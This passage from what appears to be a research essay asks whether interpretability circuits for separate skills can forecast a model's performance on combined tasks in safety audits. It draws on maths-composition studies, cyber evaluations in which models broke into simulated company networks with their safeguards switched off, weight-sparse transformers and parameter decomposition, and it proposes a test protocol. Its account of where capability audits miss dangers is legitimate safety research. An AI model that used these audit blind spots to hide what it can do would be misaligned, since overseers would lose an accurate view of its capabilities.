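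A union of circuits can also succeed at a composite task that the full model fails, because other parts of the model may interfere. In Kumon and Yanaka's translation experiment, a subnetwork was right far more often than the full model. Overestimating the model in this way is the less serious mistake in a safety audit, because it leads to an unnecessary test rather than a missed danger.

Small error rates also add up over thousands of combinations. Suppose a model can do 500 of the 4,950 pairs, and a circuit-based forecast is positive for 80% of those and 10% of the others. The forecast is negative for 100 pairs that the model can do and 4,005 that it can't. Almost 98% of the negative forecasts are right, but an auditor who relied on them would miss 100 pairs that the model can do.

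### Does skill at the parts predict skill at the whole?

An auditor could also try to forecast composite performance from test scores on the parts, without using circuits. Circuits contain more information than scores, so they might work where scores fail, but they are only worth the effort if they give better forecasts.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with maths problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. In one pair, the skills were finding the highest common factor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The composite task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

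x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. Comparing the polynomials' real roots would miss it, because x² + 1 has none. The model has to transfer the idea of a common factor from integers to polynomials.

Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%. Accuracy on a geometry skill rose by almost 70 points, from 13%. But most composite scores barely improved, and the score on the polynomial task did not improve at all. The two largest gains in composite accuracy were 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill with a related one reduced these gains substantially, so the choice of skills mattered.

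*OMEGA* is a hard test of composition because it leaves out problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. Training also raised one of the separate skills to only 22%, so failure on a composite task that needs that skill would be unsurprising. The study dates from June 2025 and can't be used to judge what current models can do in maths. But it shows that large gains on two skills can leave performance on their combination almost unchanged, as Sheng and Fu also found for models trained first on atomic proofs.

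Partial scores can also make a model look weaker than it is. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, or 69%, and finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts. If each step had an independent 69% chance of success, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 160,000.

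That estimate is far too low partly because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. The share of steps it completes is therefore lower than its success rate on the steps it attempts. Suppose the steps come in a fixed order and each succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance of finishing is then *p*³²:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
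| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Real steps vary in difficulty, but the table shows why it is risky to conclude that a model can't complete a long task. An auditor might see little difference between a model that succeeds on 96% of steps and one that succeeds on 99%, although the second would finish the task nearly three times as often.

The security company Irregular tested a newer model on both narrow and complete tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on scenarios that require it to plan, adapt and recover from failures, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between Astra's two results comes from the scoring, since solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it every time.

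### Testing the whole task

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a composite task is to give it that task. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a test, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has stronger security than the one in the April test, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

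Auditing Zero Energy piece by piece would have been difficult because nobody had a list of the task's parts. The models found routes that the designers had not planned, so an auditor could not have known in advance which circuits to combine. For the Lean proofs, by contrast, the researchers knew which atomic steps made up each composite task and could choose the circuits accordingly.

Even scores on other complete tasks gave only a rough forecast. GPT-6 Astra ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol on both Irregular's scenarios and Zero Energy, but their averages of 59% and 27% on Irregular's scenarios gave no reason to expect that Astra would always succeed on Zero Energy and Sol would always fail.

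A direct test also has limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than how the public versions would behave. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and used about $50 of computing power, so the main cost of such a test is probably building a realistic network.

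GPT-5.6 Sol failed with the whole model available, so its failures are better evidence of a missing ability than the failure of a union of a few circuits would be. They still don't prove that it could never succeed, since it might have done so with more time or better tools.

### Using circuits to choose what to test

Circuits could still help an auditor decide which combinations to test. In the example with 4,950 pairs, the forecast is positive for 845, and the model can do 400 of those. Testing only those 845 would find 80% of the pairs the model can do with about a sixth of the tests. Testing 845 pairs chosen at random would find about 85 that the model can do. Even a mediocre forecast is useful here, provided the auditor doesn't treat the untested pairs as safe.

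Understanding a circuit may also suggest particular inputs to try. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives an example from a small model trained on Python code. One of the model's circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text.

From this, the researchers worked out that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. They also expected that an extra opening bracket in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two. Both methods worked on the full model, and diluting the average also worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

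This is a forecast of a full model's behaviour from a circuit, but it concerns one skill on unusual inputs, not a combination of skills. It also depended on knowing what the circuit computes, so a mask alone would not have been enough.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Circuits might combine more predictably in models whose skills are easier to separate. Ordinary training does little to encourage this separation. Weight-sparse training sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, and gradually reduces how many it keeps. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

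The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, few enough for a person to check every place where another skill might interfere. The researchers found that keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, while deleting the circuit severely damaged performance.

Skills are harder to separate on slightly more complex tasks. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and some minor components that the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217.

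*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a role a person can describe, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An auditor could therefore understand a weight's role in one skill and still damage other skills by removing it.

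Sparsity may also make unions more specific, since the matched union outperformed the mismatched one by a somewhat larger margin in Sheng and Fu's sparse models than in their dense ones. But sparsity did not remove the need for bridge nodes.

The main obstacle is computing power. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

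They therefore propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. They call these maps bridges, which are unrelated to bridge nodes. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

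The researchers suggest building sparse copies for narrow but important areas such as deception. An auditor who used one to study combinations of skills would also have to check that the copy matches the original model on prompts that need several at once.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and looks for better building blocks than neurons or attention heads. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix *W* as approximately a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

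*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction in the incoming activations, *v*, and writes to one direction in the output, *u*. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each position in a text. During training, the method sets the others anywhere from fully off to fully on and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these settings are random, and a search finds others that change the output as much as possible.

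This training is aimed directly at interference. Let *S*₁ be the set of subcomponents that the model needs on prompt *x*₁, and *S*₂ the set it needs on prompt *x*₂. Anything that *S*₂ adds to *S*₁ is unnecessary on *x*₁, so it should make no difference there whether it is on or off. Writing *f*(*x*; *S*) for the output when only the subcomponents in *S* are on,

*f*(*x*₁; *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₁; *S*₁)

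and the same holds for *x*₂ and *S*₂. Take the earlier example of a union that failed because it restored the harmful unit *q* without *r*, the unit that offsets it. Parameter decomposition would have to keep both, because switching on *q* without *r* changes the answer. The union would then contain both and give the right answer.

Even a perfect decomposition would guarantee only retention, because the formula covers only the two prompts that the sets came from. A composite prompt may need subcomponents that are in neither set.

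The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and the model needs an average of 205 at each position. The result is still a rough approximation. With only the necessary subcomponents on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training.

The protection against interference is also incomplete. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of unnecessary subcomponents, the output differed from the original by 0.83, where 0 is a perfect match, and after 320 steps it differed by 40. The circuits in a real union aren't chosen to do damage, so real unions may do much better. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness reliable combination requires.

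### A test protocol

A test of whether circuits can forecast composite tasks has to fix each forecast before anyone sees the full model's score. It could have six steps:

1. Choose the composite tasks and the atomic tasks that each one needs. Include some composite tasks that the model will probably fail, and some that arrange the same parts differently, such as "reverse echo" and "echo reverse".
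2. Extract several circuits for each atomic task, using different random seeds. Fix the search settings, the filler and the rule for breaking ties in advance.
3. Run each matched union on its composite task and record the score as the forecast. Also record simpler forecasts, such as the product of the full model's accuracies on the atomic tasks.
4. Do the same with mismatched unions and with random sets of components. Both should match the size of the matched union and its spread over layers.
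5. Run the full model on every composite task and measure how far each forecast was from the result.
6. Extract a circuit for each composite task and identify its bridge nodes. Remove them from the full model, and compare the damage with that from removing similar components that are not bridge nodes.

The audit needs tasks that the model fails, because if the model could do every task, always predicting success would give a perfect record. The rearranged tasks show whether a forecast reflects how the parts fit together. A rule based only on which components are in the union would fail this check, as it would for OR-AND and AND-OR in Sheng and Fu's dense model.

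The test also needs enough data to separate good forecasts from lucky ones. With 200 prompts per task, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so differences between forecasts smaller than that mean little. Several dozen composite tasks would give a much better comparison than the five in the Lean benchmark.

The same test could evaluate a rule that uses only the atomic circuits, without running them on composite prompts. Such a rule would be more valuable to an auditor, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because it could cover combinations for which nobody has written a test.

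The search for bridge nodes comes last because it requires the composite circuit, which should not be needed to make a forecast. It can still help explain a forecast's errors. When a union fails on a task that the full model can do, the union probably lacks a combiner if removing the bridge nodes makes the full model fail too. If removing them makes no difference, interference within the union is more likely.
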